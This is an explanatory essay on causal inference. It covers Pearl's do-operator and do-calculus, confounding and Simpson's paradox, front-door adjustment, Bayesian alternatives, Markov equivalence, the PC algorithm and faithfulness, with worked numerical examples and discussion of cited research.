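# How people infer causes from observation, compared with the do-operator of formal causal inference

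## Seeing and doing: the basic ideas

Causal inference is the study of what would happen if something were changed, and of how to work that out from observations in which nobody changed anything. The usual first example is a barometer. Low air pressure brings storms and also moves the barometer's needle, so a low reading is good evidence that a storm is coming. But setting the needle to "low" by hand doesn't affect the weather. The psychologists Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, use this example to distinguish two uses of causal knowledge, predicting events from signs and bringing events about. Knowing that air pressure affects both the needle and the weather serves both purposes, since it implies that the needle can be used to predict a storm but not to cause one.

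In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this distinction, the do-operator. P(y|x) is the probability of y when X is observed to have the value x, and P(y|do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets X to x from outside. The probability of a storm is high given a low barometer reading, but given do(low reading) it is the same as on an ordinary day. Pearl and others then developed a method for computing the effects of actions from data recorded without anyone taking those actions. Psychologists adopted the method, partly as a standard for evaluating people's causal judgments and partly as a theory of how people make them. Both uses are open to argument, since people held causal beliefs, many of them correct, long before causal graphs existed.

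The method is necessary because nobody observes causation directly. In his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (reprinted by Renascence Editions), David Hume imagined a person with excellent reasoning suddenly brought into the world. This person would see one event follow another, but nothing more that could be called a cause. In *Revisiting Hume in the 21st century*, Ichien and Cheng argue that causal relations are absent from the mind's input, so the mind must infer them. They apply this even to causes that people tend to think they can see, such as a rolling ball hitting a stationary one and setting it moving. Seen from a cloud drifting along at the first ball's speed, the first ball appears to sit still until the second knocks it away. The second ball then looks like the cause, although the physical event is the same.

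Statistics has the same difficulty. A joint distribution gives the frequency of every combination of the variables' values while the system runs undisturbed. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, points out that such a distribution does not determine how the frequencies would change if someone intervened. He writes that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption", and a larger sample does not remove the need for one. Enough data will correct a wrong initial guess about a frequency, but a wrong guess about what causes what does as much damage as before. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), who compare three frameworks for the subject in *Causal Inference*, start from the same premise.

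### Graphs and equations

The assumptions go into a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The variables with arrows into X are its direct causes, or parents. An arrow from X to Y assumes only that X may influence Y, by an amount that can be determined from the data. Pearl stresses that leaving an arrow out is the stronger assumption, because it rules out that influence entirely.

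Three variables are enough to show how a causal graph relates to patterns in data. In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. In an example from the lecture course *Computational Cognitive Science* (Peters, 2025), a switch closes a circuit and the circuit lights a lamp. The switch and the lamp are associated, but once the state of the circuit is known, the switch provides no further information about the lamp. In the barometer example, pressure is a common cause, with arrows running from it to the needle and to the storm. The needle and the storm are associated, but not among days with the same pressure. A common cause that makes two variables associated in this way, without one causing the other, is a confounder.

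Common effects (also called colliders) behave in the opposite way. When two fair coins are tossed, the result of one gives no information about the other. But if a truthful witness reports that at least one coin landed tails, anyone who then sees heads on the first coin knows that the second is tails. The coins do not influence each other, but the report depends on both, and hearing it makes each coin informative about the other.

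A confounder can't be defined by statistics alone, as anything associated with both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, because, as Pearl points out, any intermediate step also fits that definition. If a drug works by lowering blood pressure, then blood pressure is associated with both the drug and recovery, but it isn't a confounder. In a causal diagram, it differs from a confounder only in the direction of the arrow between it and the drug.

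A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, giving its value from its direct causes and an unobserved noise term that stands for everything the model omits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a small one, without noise, for a gas grill:

- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- flame = gas level × igniter
- how well the meat cooks = flame × meat on the grill

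The knob runs from 0 to 3, and the yes-or-no variables are 1 or 0. With everything on and the knob at 3, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

In each of these equations, the terms on the right determine the value on the left. For example, in y = βx + u, x might be the severity of a disease and y the severity of a symptom. Rearranging this as x = (y − u)/β is valid algebra, but as a causal equation it would mean that the symptom causes the disease. The arrows in the graph show the direction of causation.

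### What do(x) changes

An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the model, do(x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x, which deletes every arrow into X in the graph. All other equations and arrows stay the same. Suppose somebody pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, holding the flame at 1 regardless of the gas level. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3 because the flame does not affect the gas.

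A deliberate act counts as an intervention on X only if it is unconnected with the other causes of Y and can affect Y only through X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who checks the air pressure and then chooses a barometer reading to match, so the reading still correlates with storms. In another case, an experimenter gives patients a useless drug and they get better through a placebo effect, so taking the drug correlates with recovery even though the drug itself did nothing.

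Both of those conditions are causal, so the do-operator cannot explain causation to somebody who has no causal notions. The encyclopedia answers that testing whether X causes Y requires causal knowledge about other matters, such as what changed X, but not prior knowledge of whether X causes Y. That seems right, since otherwise nobody could learn anything from experiments. But it means the formalism avoids Hume's problem without solving it.

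The same deletion works on probabilities. Suppose the graph has no loops and the noise terms are independent of one another, which in practice means that no confounder is missing from the graph. Then the joint distribution splits into one factor for each variable, namely its probability given its parents (pa):

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

Setting X to x removes the factor for X and leaves the rest alone:

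P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over every variable except X

This holds for combinations of values in which X = x; every other combination has probability zero. In the barometer example, where Z is the pressure, X the reading and Y the storm, the undisturbed distribution is P(z)P(x|z)P(y|z). Under do(x), the factor P(x|z) is removed, leaving P(z)P(y|z). Summing over all values of the pressure gives P(y), so setting the needle does not change the probability of a storm.

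### A drug that looks harmful

Nobody is tempted to push barometer needles. Medical records are another matter. Suppose that half of all patients with some illness are severe cases, and that doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. In severe cases 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it; in mild cases, 90% and 80%. A thousand patients would then look like this:

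| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

The drug adds ten points to the recovery rate in both severe and mild cases. But treated patients recover less often than untreated ones, 58% against 72%, because four in five of the treated patients were severe cases to begin with. Severity is a confounder, with one arrow to the drug and another to recovery.

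To find the effect of giving the drug, drop the factor that describes how doctors choose, P(drug | severity), and keep the mix of patients as it is:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60

So the drug helps. The 58% in the records comes from the same recovery rates with different weights, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9. In symbols, with s for severity, the whole difference between seeing and doing is the last factor:

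P(y|x) = Σₛ P(y|x,s) P(s|x)

P(y|do(x)) = Σₛ P(y|x,s) P(s)

Lattimore and Ong (2018), in *A Primer on Causal Analysis*, apply the second formula to preschool. If better-off parents are more likely to send their children, and those children are more likely to finish high school anyway, a raw comparison overstates the benefit of preschool. A randomized trial gets the same result as the formula by changing how treatment is assigned. In the drug example, a coin toss replaces the doctor's judgment, which removes the arrow from severity to the drug, so seeing and doing give the same answer. A trial of the imaginary drug would find 70% and 60%, apart from chance variation.

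Observational records can also make a harmful drug look beneficial. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example in which 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone were given the drug, compared with 40% if no one were. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this example develops only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Most resistant people survive with or without the drug.

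Statisticians call the reversal in the table Simpson's paradox. Pearl (2012), in *Judea Pearl on correlation, causation and the psychology of Simpson's paradox*, asks why it strikes people as impossible when the arithmetic allows it. People are willing to bet that no drug could help men, help women, and harm the population as a whole. He argues that they take this to be a question about doing, and that in this sense such a drug really is impossible as long as it does not change anyone's sex. He also argues that they mentally use the do-calculus, his own set of rules for reasoning about do(x). The first claim is easy to accept, but the second is a large psychological claim that the essay supports with little more than a shared intuition.

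Splitting patients into groups can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but doctors assign the drug by coin toss, and "severe" describes a patient's condition a week into treatment. The drug now makes severe illness more common, which in turn affects recovery. No arrow runs into the drug, so the overall comparison is the correct one. It shows that the drug does harm, since 58% of patients recover with it and 72% without it. The same data now lead to the opposite conclusion because the causal graph is different.

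### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Doing covers questions such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. Imagining covers questions about events that did not happen, such as whether a headache that went away after someone took an aspirin would have gone away without it. No experiment can show this, because the same person cannot both take and not take the aspirin on the same occasion.

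The difficulty shows up in the original drug example, with severity as the confounder, when we ask whether the drug would have cured a mild patient who went without it and did not recover. Out of every hundred mild patients, 80 recover without the drug and 90 with it. If the drug never hurts anyone, it cures 10 of the 20 who would otherwise stay ill, so the chance that it would have cured this patient is 50%. But if it cures all 20 and prevents 10 of the other 80 from recovering, 90 still recover and the chance is 100%. No records or trial could distinguish these two cases. Choosing between them takes the equations of a structural causal model, which specify how the same patient would fare under either treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues have the equations for their own example, and they compute that about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. They also prove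 that data from one level almost never settle questions at the level above.

All of these calculations began with a graph that somebody wrote down. Lattimore and Ong separate discovering a graph from using it, and ordinary people face both tasks as much as statisticians do. People form causal beliefs quickly, although discovery looks hopeless when ten variables alone allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ loop-free graphs by Peters's count. Waldmann and Hagmayer list some of the cues people use: the order of events, their own manipulations, what others tell them, and what they already believe. This raises the questions of where the graph comes from, how far its source can be trusted, and how people combine a graph with what they have seen to work out what would happen if they acted.

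## How the do-calculus gets effects of actions from observations

The drug example was easy because the records included severity, the only confounder. Often the confounder is not recorded. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) opens with farmers who fumigate soil to kill eelworms and so raise their oat yields. The farmers insist on choosing the plots themselves, and their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody counted. Last year's population also affects this year's, so the fumigated plots differ from the others even before fumigation. Adjusting for last year's count would solve the problem if the count existed.

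The do-calculus is a set of rules for finding out whether the effect of an action can be calculated from the measured variables when others in the causal graph are unmeasured. An effect is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the measured variables determine it uniquely. Two models with the same graph and the same distribution of measured variables, but different effects of the action, are enough to show that the effect is not identifiable.

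### Open and blocked paths

A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows that joins them, whichever way the arrows point. As in the lamp, barometer and coin examples, knowing the middle variable removes the association in a chain or a common cause and creates one in a common effect. Pearl combines these facts into a test that works on a graph of any size. A set of known variables S blocks a path if the path contains at least one of the following:

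- a variable in S that is not a common effect on that path
- a common effect on that path, where S includes neither the common effect itself nor anything further downstream of it

The downstream clause is needed because an effect of a common effect also carries information about the common effect. In the example of the two coins and the witness, conditioning on a newspaper story based on the witness's report makes the coins dependent, just as conditioning on the report does. If S blocks every path between X and Y, then S "d-separates" them, and X and Y are independent given S in every distribution that the graph can produce.

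Some of the association between X and Y may come from the influence of X, and some from paths that enter X through an arrow pointing at it. Pearl calls these back-door paths. A set S meets the back-door criterion if it contains no effect of X and blocks every back-door path from X to Y. In that case

P(y|do(x)) = Σₛ P(y|x,s) P(s)

This is the formula from the drug example, where the only back-door path was drug ← severity → recovery. S can now be any set that passes the test. Pearl notes that all such sets give the same answer, so an analyst can pick whichever is cheapest to measure.

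Adding variables to S is not always safer. Suppose a firm assigns a bookkeeping course to half of its 400 employees by coin toss. Half of the employees are good with customers, and the course does not affect this. The firm then promotes 90% of those who have both advantages, 50% of those who have one and 10% of those who have neither.

| | Took course | Of these, good with customers | No course | Of these, good with customers |
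|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted | 140 | 90 (64%) | 60 | 50 (83%) |
| Not promoted | 60 | 10 (17%) | 140 | 50 (36%) |
| All | 200 | 100 (50%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |

The last row correctly shows no effect. But an analyst who adjusts for promotion gets about 40% with the course and 60% without it, and concludes that bookkeeping lessons make people worse with customers. This happens because promotion is a common effect of the course and other advantages, so promoted employees who skipped the course probably needed some other advantage to be promoted.

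The criterion excludes promotion because promotion is an effect of the course. But adjusting for a variable that X does not affect can also bias the estimate. In one of Pearl's diagrams, a variable C influences both X and Y, so the analyst has to adjust for it. C also has two causes, one that affects X and one that affects Y by routes that bypass C. Adjusting for C blocks the short path X ← C → Y but opens the long path through C's two causes. The analyst can fix this by also adjusting for another variable on the long path. So "control for everything measured before the treatment" is not a safe rule, and an analyst needs the graph to see when it fails.

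### The three rules

When no measured set passes the back-door test, the effect may still be identifiable through a longer derivation. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) states three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). X, Y, Z and W are any sets of variables with no members in common, and X or W may be empty. Each rule holds if X and W together separate Y from Z in a version of the graph with certain arrows deleted.

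Rule 1, ignoring an observation:

P(y|do(x), z, w) = P(y|do(x), w)

If X and W separate Y from Z in the graph with the arrows into X deleted, then someone who has set x and seen w learns nothing more about Y from seeing z.

Rule 2, exchanging an action for an observation:

P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), z, w)

Deleting the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z leaves only back-door paths between Z and Y. If X and W block all of these paths, any remaining association between Z and Y in the full graph comes from Z's influence on Y, so it makes no difference whether someone sets z or observes it.

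Rule 3, dropping an action:

P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), w)

We first delete the arrows into X, then the arrows into every member of Z that does not directly or indirectly cause anything in W. If X and W now separate Y from Z, setting Z does not affect Y.

The barometer shows why rule 3 needs its exception. Rule 3 gives the familiar result that P(storm|do(low reading)) = P(storm). Suppose we also have a photograph of the needle, W. A photograph of a low reading is normally a sign of a storm, but not if somebody pushed the needle down. So P(storm|do(low reading), photograph) differs from P(storm|photograph), and the action has to stay in the expression. Because the needle affects the photograph, the exception keeps the arrow from pressure to the needle in the graph. The path from needle to storm therefore remains open, and the rule does not apply.

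Rule 1 of the do-calculus follows from rules 2 and 3. Huang and Valtorta (2012) show in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* that whenever rule 1 applies, rule 2 can turn the observation into an action and rule 3 can then drop that action. Pearl had told a reader that the three rules were independent, but he later corrected himself.

Deriving the back-door formula takes two applications of the do-calculus rules. Probability theory gives P(y|do(x)) = Σₛ P(y|do(x),s) P(s|do(x)). Rule 2 replaces the first do(x) on the right with x because S blocks the back-door paths, and rule 3 removes the second because X does not affect S.

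### The front door

Pearl's best-known use of the rules concerns smoking (X), tar in the lungs (M) and lung cancer (Y). Suppose that smoking causes cancer only through tar, and that an unmeasured gene (U) makes people both crave nicotine and develop cancer. The graph is X → M → Y together with X ← U → Y. The back-door path through the gene contains no measured variable, so adjustment is impossible. The rules still reach a formula:

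1. P(y|do(x)) = Σₘ P(y|do(x), m) P(m|do(x)). This is ordinary probability, with the cases divided by the amount of tar.
2. P(m|do(x)) = P(m|x), by rule 2. Without the arrow out of X, the only path from X to M is X ← U → Y ← M, and the common effect Y blocks it.
3. P(y|do(x), m) = P(y|do(x), do(m)), by rule 2. Without the arrows into X and out of M, the graph contains only X → M and U → Y, so nothing connects M to Y.
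4. P(y|do(x), do(m)) = P(y|do(m)), by rule 3. Without the arrows into X and M, X has no arrows left. In words, smoking matters only through tar, and someone has now fixed the tar.
5. P(y|do(m)) = Σₓ′ P(y|do(m), x′) P(x′|do(m)). This is ordinary probability again, with the cases now divided by smoking.
6. P(x′|do(m)) = P(x′), by rule 3, since putting tar into people's lungs does not change whether they smoke.
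7. P(y|do(m), x′) = P(y|m, x′), by rule 2. The back-door path from M to Y is M ← X ← U → Y, and knowing whether the person smokes blocks it.

Substituting each line into the one before gives the front-door formula:

P(y|do(x)) = Σₘ P(m|x) Σₓ′ P(y|m,x′) P(x′)

Smoking appears twice in the formula, in different roles. The x in P(m|x) is the value somebody imposes. The x′ in the second sum ranges over the values people chose for themselves, and adjusting for it blocks the path through the gene.

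Now some numbers, invented and much too high for real cancer. Half the population smokes. Tar is present in 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. The cancer rates are:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Tar | 70% | 40% |
| No tar | 50% | 20% |

The records alone make smoking look very dangerous:

P(cancer | smoker) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68

P(cancer | non-smoker) = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.22

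The difference is 0.46. For the causal effect, start with the inner sum, the effect of tar adjusted for smoking:

P(cancer | do(tar)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

P(cancer | do(no tar)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35

Then weight these by how often smoking and not smoking lead to tar:

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.53

P(cancer | do(not smoke)) = 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.37

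Smoking therefore adds 0.16 to the chance of cancer, about a third of the raw difference. This is also the product of the two links in the chain, since smoking raises the chance of tar by 0.8 and tar raises the chance of cancer by 0.2. The remaining 0.30 comes from the gene. An analyst who compared smokers with non-smokers at the same level of tar would find a difference of exactly 0.30, and could easily mistake it for a direct effect of smoking.

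We can check the formula's correction for the unmeasured gene by constructing a population in which the gene is known. Suppose half the people carry it, and 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers smoke. Without tar, 60% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers get cancer, and tar adds 20 percentage points in both groups. This population produces exactly the table above. If everyone in it had to smoke, the cancer rate would be 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6) + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.53, the same as the front-door answer.

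The formula holds for any variable or set of variables M that meets three conditions. M must lie on every directed path from X to Y, no open back-door path may connect X to M, and X must block every back-door path from M to Y. The eelworm problem needs a longer formula of the same kind, which uses eelworm counts from before the treatment, after it and at the end of the season.

### Where no formula exists

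Without tar in the records and the graph, only X → Y and a hidden confounder, X ← U → Y, remain, and the rules cannot derive the effect of smoking from the data. The only data are the cancer rates of 68% among smokers and 22% among non-smokers. In one population that fits them, the gene has no effect and smoking adds the full 46 percentage points. In another, half the people carry the gene, and 96% of carriers and 4% of the others smoke. Whether they smoke or not, 70% of carriers and 20% of the others get cancer. Smokers then get cancer at a rate of 0.96 × 0.7 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.68 and non-smokers at 0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.2 = 0.22, although smoking has no effect. Both populations fit the graph, since an arrow means only that an influence is possible, and data from more patients would not distinguish them.

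Adding an intermediate variable does not always help. If the hidden confounder affects smoking and tar instead of smoking and cancer, the effect of smoking on cancer is again unidentifiable. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, describe a simple test by Jin Tian and Pearl for the effect of a single variable X on all the others together. In the graph, a two-headed link connects any two variables with a hidden common cause. The effect is identifiable exactly when no path made only of such links leads from X to a variable that X directly affects. In the front-door graph, X directly affects only M, and the only two-headed link is between X and Y, so the effect is identifiable.

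### Completeness

Pearl proved in 1995 that the three rules never give a wrong answer, but he only conjectured that they were sufficient. An analyst who couldn't find a derivation might have missed one, or might have needed a fourth rule. In 2006, Huang and Valtorta, in the work cited above, and Shpitser and Pearl independently proved that the three rules are sufficient. If an effect is identifiable from the graph and the observed distribution, some sequence of the rules and ordinary probability steps will reach a formula for it. If no sequence does, no other method can compute the effect without added assumptions, for example about the shape of the equations.

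Both proofs use an algorithm. Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer (2026) point out in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm* that the calculus does not prescribe the order in which to apply its rules, so a person working by hand may search for a long time. Shpitser and Pearl's ID algorithm removes the guesswork. It sorts the variables into groups connected by hidden confounders, solves a smaller problem for each group and multiplies the results. In the smoking graph, the groups are {X, Y} and {M}. For {M}, the algorithm obtains P(m|x). For {X, Y}, it reconstructs P(x′) P(y|m,x′) and sums over x′. The product of the two results is the front-door formula.

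The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the graph. When it fails, it returns the part of the graph responsible, which Shpitser and Pearl call a hedge. A hedge consists of two groups of variables, one inside the other, each connected by hidden confounders and both leading to the same variables on the way to Y. X is in the larger group but not the smaller one. Shpitser and Pearl prove that an effect is unidentifiable exactly when the graph contains a hedge for it or for some part of it, and that the rules are also complete for effects within a subgroup, P(y|do(x), z).

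These theorems assume one body of observational data covering all the measured variables. Researchers often have data from different sources instead, such as a trial from one city and records from another. In a 2012 lecture, Pearl imagines a trial in Los Angeles whose results a planner wants to apply in New York, where the distribution of some variable Z is different. If Z is age, the planner should reweight the Los Angeles results by New York's ages. If Z is language skill, which reflects age but doesn't affect the outcome, and the two cities have the same age distribution, the results carry over unchanged. The difference in Z could look the same in both cases, so the planner can tell which correction to make only from the causal graph.

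With such patchworks of data, completeness can fail. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, give what they believe is the first general definition of completeness, confirm the classical results under it, and then construct a counterexample. A hidden cause affects X and Z, X affects W, and Z affects T. Three separate datasets cover X with Z, X with T, and Z with W, and the problem is to find how W and T go together. In the models they use, the correlation of W and T equals

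corr(X,T) × corr(Z,W) / corr(X,Z)

If X and Z are uncorrelated, all the correlations are zero and W and T are independent, but the formula becomes 0/0. So the data always determine the answer, but the rules can only produce single expressions made of sums, products and ratios, and no such expression covers every case. A formula with two cases would solve this problem, but the example still shows that the do-calculus is complete only relative to a kind of data.

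### Does causal inference need new notation?

Pearl has long argued that probability theory cannot express a fact like "mud does not cause rain". Statisticians who use Bayesian inference, which starts with prior probabilities for unknowns and updates them on data, tend to think their method can handle any problem of uncertainty. In *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, Lattimore and Rohde (2019) solve each of four standard causal problems with both the do-calculus and Bayesian inference.

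Their method is to put the world before the intervention and the world after it into one probability model. They draw the graph once for the recorded cases and give each variable a parameter for how it depends on its direct causes. They then draw it a second time with the treatment fixed and the arrows into it removed. The two copies share every parameter except the treatment's. Data from the first copy update the shared parameters (θ), and these predict the outcome in the second:

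P(outcome after | data, treatment) = ∫ P(θ | data) P(outcome after | θ, treatment) dθ

In a Simpson's paradox example with 850 patients, where a third variable affects both treatment and recovery, the do-calculus gives recovery rates of 0.438 and 0.636 for the two treatments. A Bayesian calculation without the do-operator gives 0.439 and 0.630. The small difference comes from the prior and shrinks as the data grow.

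Lattimore and Rohde concede that they have to state explicitly in their model what an intervention changes and what it leaves alone, which is the same causal assumption that is built into the do-operator. They also concede that hidden confounders make the calculation unwieldy. For the front-door graph, they had to rearrange the model to eliminate the hidden variable, and they call the resulting expression "a distinctly *Pearlian* one". They know of no systematic way to find such rearrangements without the do-calculus, though they suspect that the ID algorithm could be adapted. In a shorter paper, *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019), they describe the advantage of their approach as mostly conceptual, since it lets Bayesians state causal assumptions in a familiar form.

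The Bayesian version also handles small samples properly, and it can still produce an answer or a range when the effect is unidentifiable. But that answer depends on the prior however much data is collected. Someone who gives even odds to the two tarless populations above, one where smoking adds 46 points and one where it adds nothing, will still give even odds after a million patients, because the records are equally likely in both. Pearl had made the same point in a passage that the blog post *Apparently I'm half-Bayesian* quotes, where he recalls believing that errors in prior probabilities lose their influence as observations accumulate, and says he now knows that this is false in general.

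Pearl had also conceded in his 1995 paper that its approach was equivalent to one he had used earlier, in which he treated interventions as extra variables in an enlarged probability model and obtained their effects by ordinary conditioning. So the disagreement is narrower than the rhetoric on either side suggests. Lattimore and Rohde show that causal inference doesn't need new rules of calculation, but they neither show nor claim that it can do without causal assumptions.

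### The graph comes first

The do-calculus takes the causal graph as an input. In his 1995 paper, Pearl aims to test whether a given set of assumptions is sufficient for computing an effect, and he leaves the choice of assumptions to people who know the subject. He also describes the calculus as complete "given that the graph is correct".

In the smoking example, the answer of 0.16 depends on arrows missing from the graph. Smoking must not cause cancer except through tar, and no hidden factor may affect both smoking and tar, or both tar and cancer. Suppose instead that the gene affects tar and cancer but not smoking. Lodato and colleagues work out this variant, and the algorithm returns Σₘ P(m|x) P(y|x,m), which equals P(y|x). Smoking then has no back-door path to cancer, so its effect is the whole 0.46. Both graphs can produce exactly the same table of smokers, tar and cancer.

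## Why observation alone rarely settles what causes what

Different causal graphs often fit the same records equally well. The chain switch → circuit → lamp, the reversed chain lamp → circuit → switch, and the common cause switch ← circuit → lamp all imply that the switch and the lamp are independent given the circuit, so more records won't distinguish these three graphs. In a common effect, switch → circuit ← lamp, the switch and the lamp are independent but become dependent given the circuit. No other graph of the three variables implies this pattern.

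Thomas Verma and Pearl proved a general rule. Two graphs without hidden variables imply the same independences exactly when they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same common effects among causes that are not themselves linked. Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, used the rule to sort every possible graph into groups of equivalents. Three variables allow 25 graphs, which fall into 11 groups:

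| Links among the three variables | Groups | Graphs in each group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 3 | 2 |
| Two, meeting in a common effect | 3 | 1 |
| Two, in a chain or from a common cause | 3 | 3 |
| Three | 1 | 6 |

The numbers grow quickly. OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists 543 graphs for four variables and 29,281 for five, on the way to Peters's figure of about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. Kuipers and Moffa (2012), in *Uniform random generation of large acyclic digraphs*, give the formula behind the list, where a(n) is the number of graphs with n variables and a(0) = 1:

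a(n) = Σₖ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ × C(n,k) × 2^(k(n−k)) × a(n−k), for k from 1 to n

Every loop-free graph has at least one variable without causes. For each k, the formula multiplies the number of ways to choose k such variables, C(n,k), by the number of ways to include or omit arrows from them to the others, and by the number of graphs the others can form. The alternating signs correct for graphs counted more than once. For three variables, the total is 36 − 12 + 1 = 25 graphs.

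Different causal graphs can imply the same independences between variables, so observing those independences often leaves many graphs possible, especially when the graphs are sparse. Reversing an arrow leaves all the independences unchanged if the two variables it joins have the same other causes, or none. Sparse graphs have many separate arrows like this, and each one doubles the number of equivalent graphs, so ten of them give at least 1,024. In *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) prove that if the average number of links per variable stays fixed, the expected number of equivalent graphs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Gillispie and Perlman found that groups of equivalent ten-variable graphs have only 3.73 members on average, although only about 7% of the graphs are alone in their group. But Jahn and colleagues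 point out that such averages count every possible graph equally, and most possible graphs have many arrows, whereas useful causal graphs are probably much sparser.

### From independences back to a graph

Discovery algorithms start with the independences and look for the graphs that imply them. One of the best known is PC, named after the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (Heckerman, 2013) gives an example in which a car's battery and fuel supply affect whether the car starts, and starting affects whether it moves. Suppose we add headlights, which depend on the battery, and give PC records of all five variables from a great many cars. Suppose also that its independence tests are all correct.

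1. PC links every pair of variables, which makes ten links.
2. It removes the link between any two variables that are independent. Fuel is independent of the battery and of the headlights, so two links go.
3. It removes the link between any two variables that are independent given a third. Given the battery, the headlights carry no information about starting or moving. Given starting, neither the battery nor the fuel carries any about moving. Four more links go, and four remain: headlights–battery, battery–starting, fuel–starting and starting–moving. (With more variables, PC would go on to condition on two at a time, then three.)
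4. It looks for common effects. Battery and fuel both have a link to starting but not to each other, and they were independent without any knowledge of starting. So starting must be their common effect, and both arrows point to it.
5. It fills in the arrows that now have only one possible direction. If moving caused starting, then starting would be a common effect of the battery and moving, and those two would be associated given starting. Step 3 found that they aren't, so starting causes moving.

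PC narrows the 29,281 possible graphs to two, which differ only in the direction of the link between the battery and the headlights. Anyone who knows cars can tell which direction is right, but the independences are also consistent with working headlights keeping the battery charged.

An experiment can help show which of two things causes the other when observation can't. *Bayesian Causal Induction* (Ortega, 2011) describes a box with a green light and a red light that tend to agree, where it is equally likely beforehand that green causes red or that red causes green. Seeing both lights on leaves the odds even. Now suppose someone switches the green light on by hand, and the red light comes on too. The chance of this was 3/4 if green causes red, but only 1/2 if red causes green, because then the switch doesn't affect the red light, which is on half the time. The probability that green causes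 red therefore rises from 1/2 to (3/4) / (3/4 + 1/2) = 3/5.

### Effects that leave no trace

In step 2, PC treats independence as a sign that there is no direct causal link. This assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums up faithfulness as "no causation without correlation". The Markov condition says that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything that is not its effect. This is roughly the converse of faithfulness, "no correlation without causation".

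Suppose exercise makes people eat more (an effect of 0.8 in standard units), eating more makes them heavier (0.5), and exercise also burns off weight directly (−0.4). The effect of exercise through food is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which cancels the direct effect, so exercise and weight are uncorrelated even though exercise affects weight in two ways.

PC infers the wrong graph here. In step 2, it removes the link between exercise and weight. Food intake is still linked to both, and exercise and weight were independent without conditioning on food intake, so in step 4 PC makes food intake their common effect (exercise → food ← weight). This graph implies that dieting cannot change anyone's weight, although it can in the model that generated the data.

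Defenders of faithfulness usually argue that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. If the strengths of the effects were drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of exact cancellation would be zero. Kennaway replies that some systems exist to produce this cancellation. A good thermostat, for example, turns the heating up just enough to offset cold weather, so the room's temperature hardly changes.

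Kennaway simulated a simple controller of this kind. Its output rises when the controlled variable is below the target and falls when it is above, while a random outside disturbance keeps changing the variable. If the output is heating, the variable is room temperature and the disturbance is the weather, the correlation between heating and temperature was 0.002, although each directly affects the other. The correlation between heating and the weather was −0.999, although the weather affects the heating only through the temperature. The temperature had almost no correlation with the weather. Someone who had only these records would probably conclude that the heating responds to the weather and has no effect on the room. Collecting more data would not help, and a better thermostat would make the heating's effect even harder to detect.

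These rooms contain a causal loop, since temperature also affects heating, and PC was not designed for loops. But Kennaway reviews several methods that allow loops or feedback over time and argues that their assumptions also exclude controllers. Kennaway also says that such systems are everywhere in biology and the social sciences, which is plausible for body temperature but much harder to assess for something like an economy.

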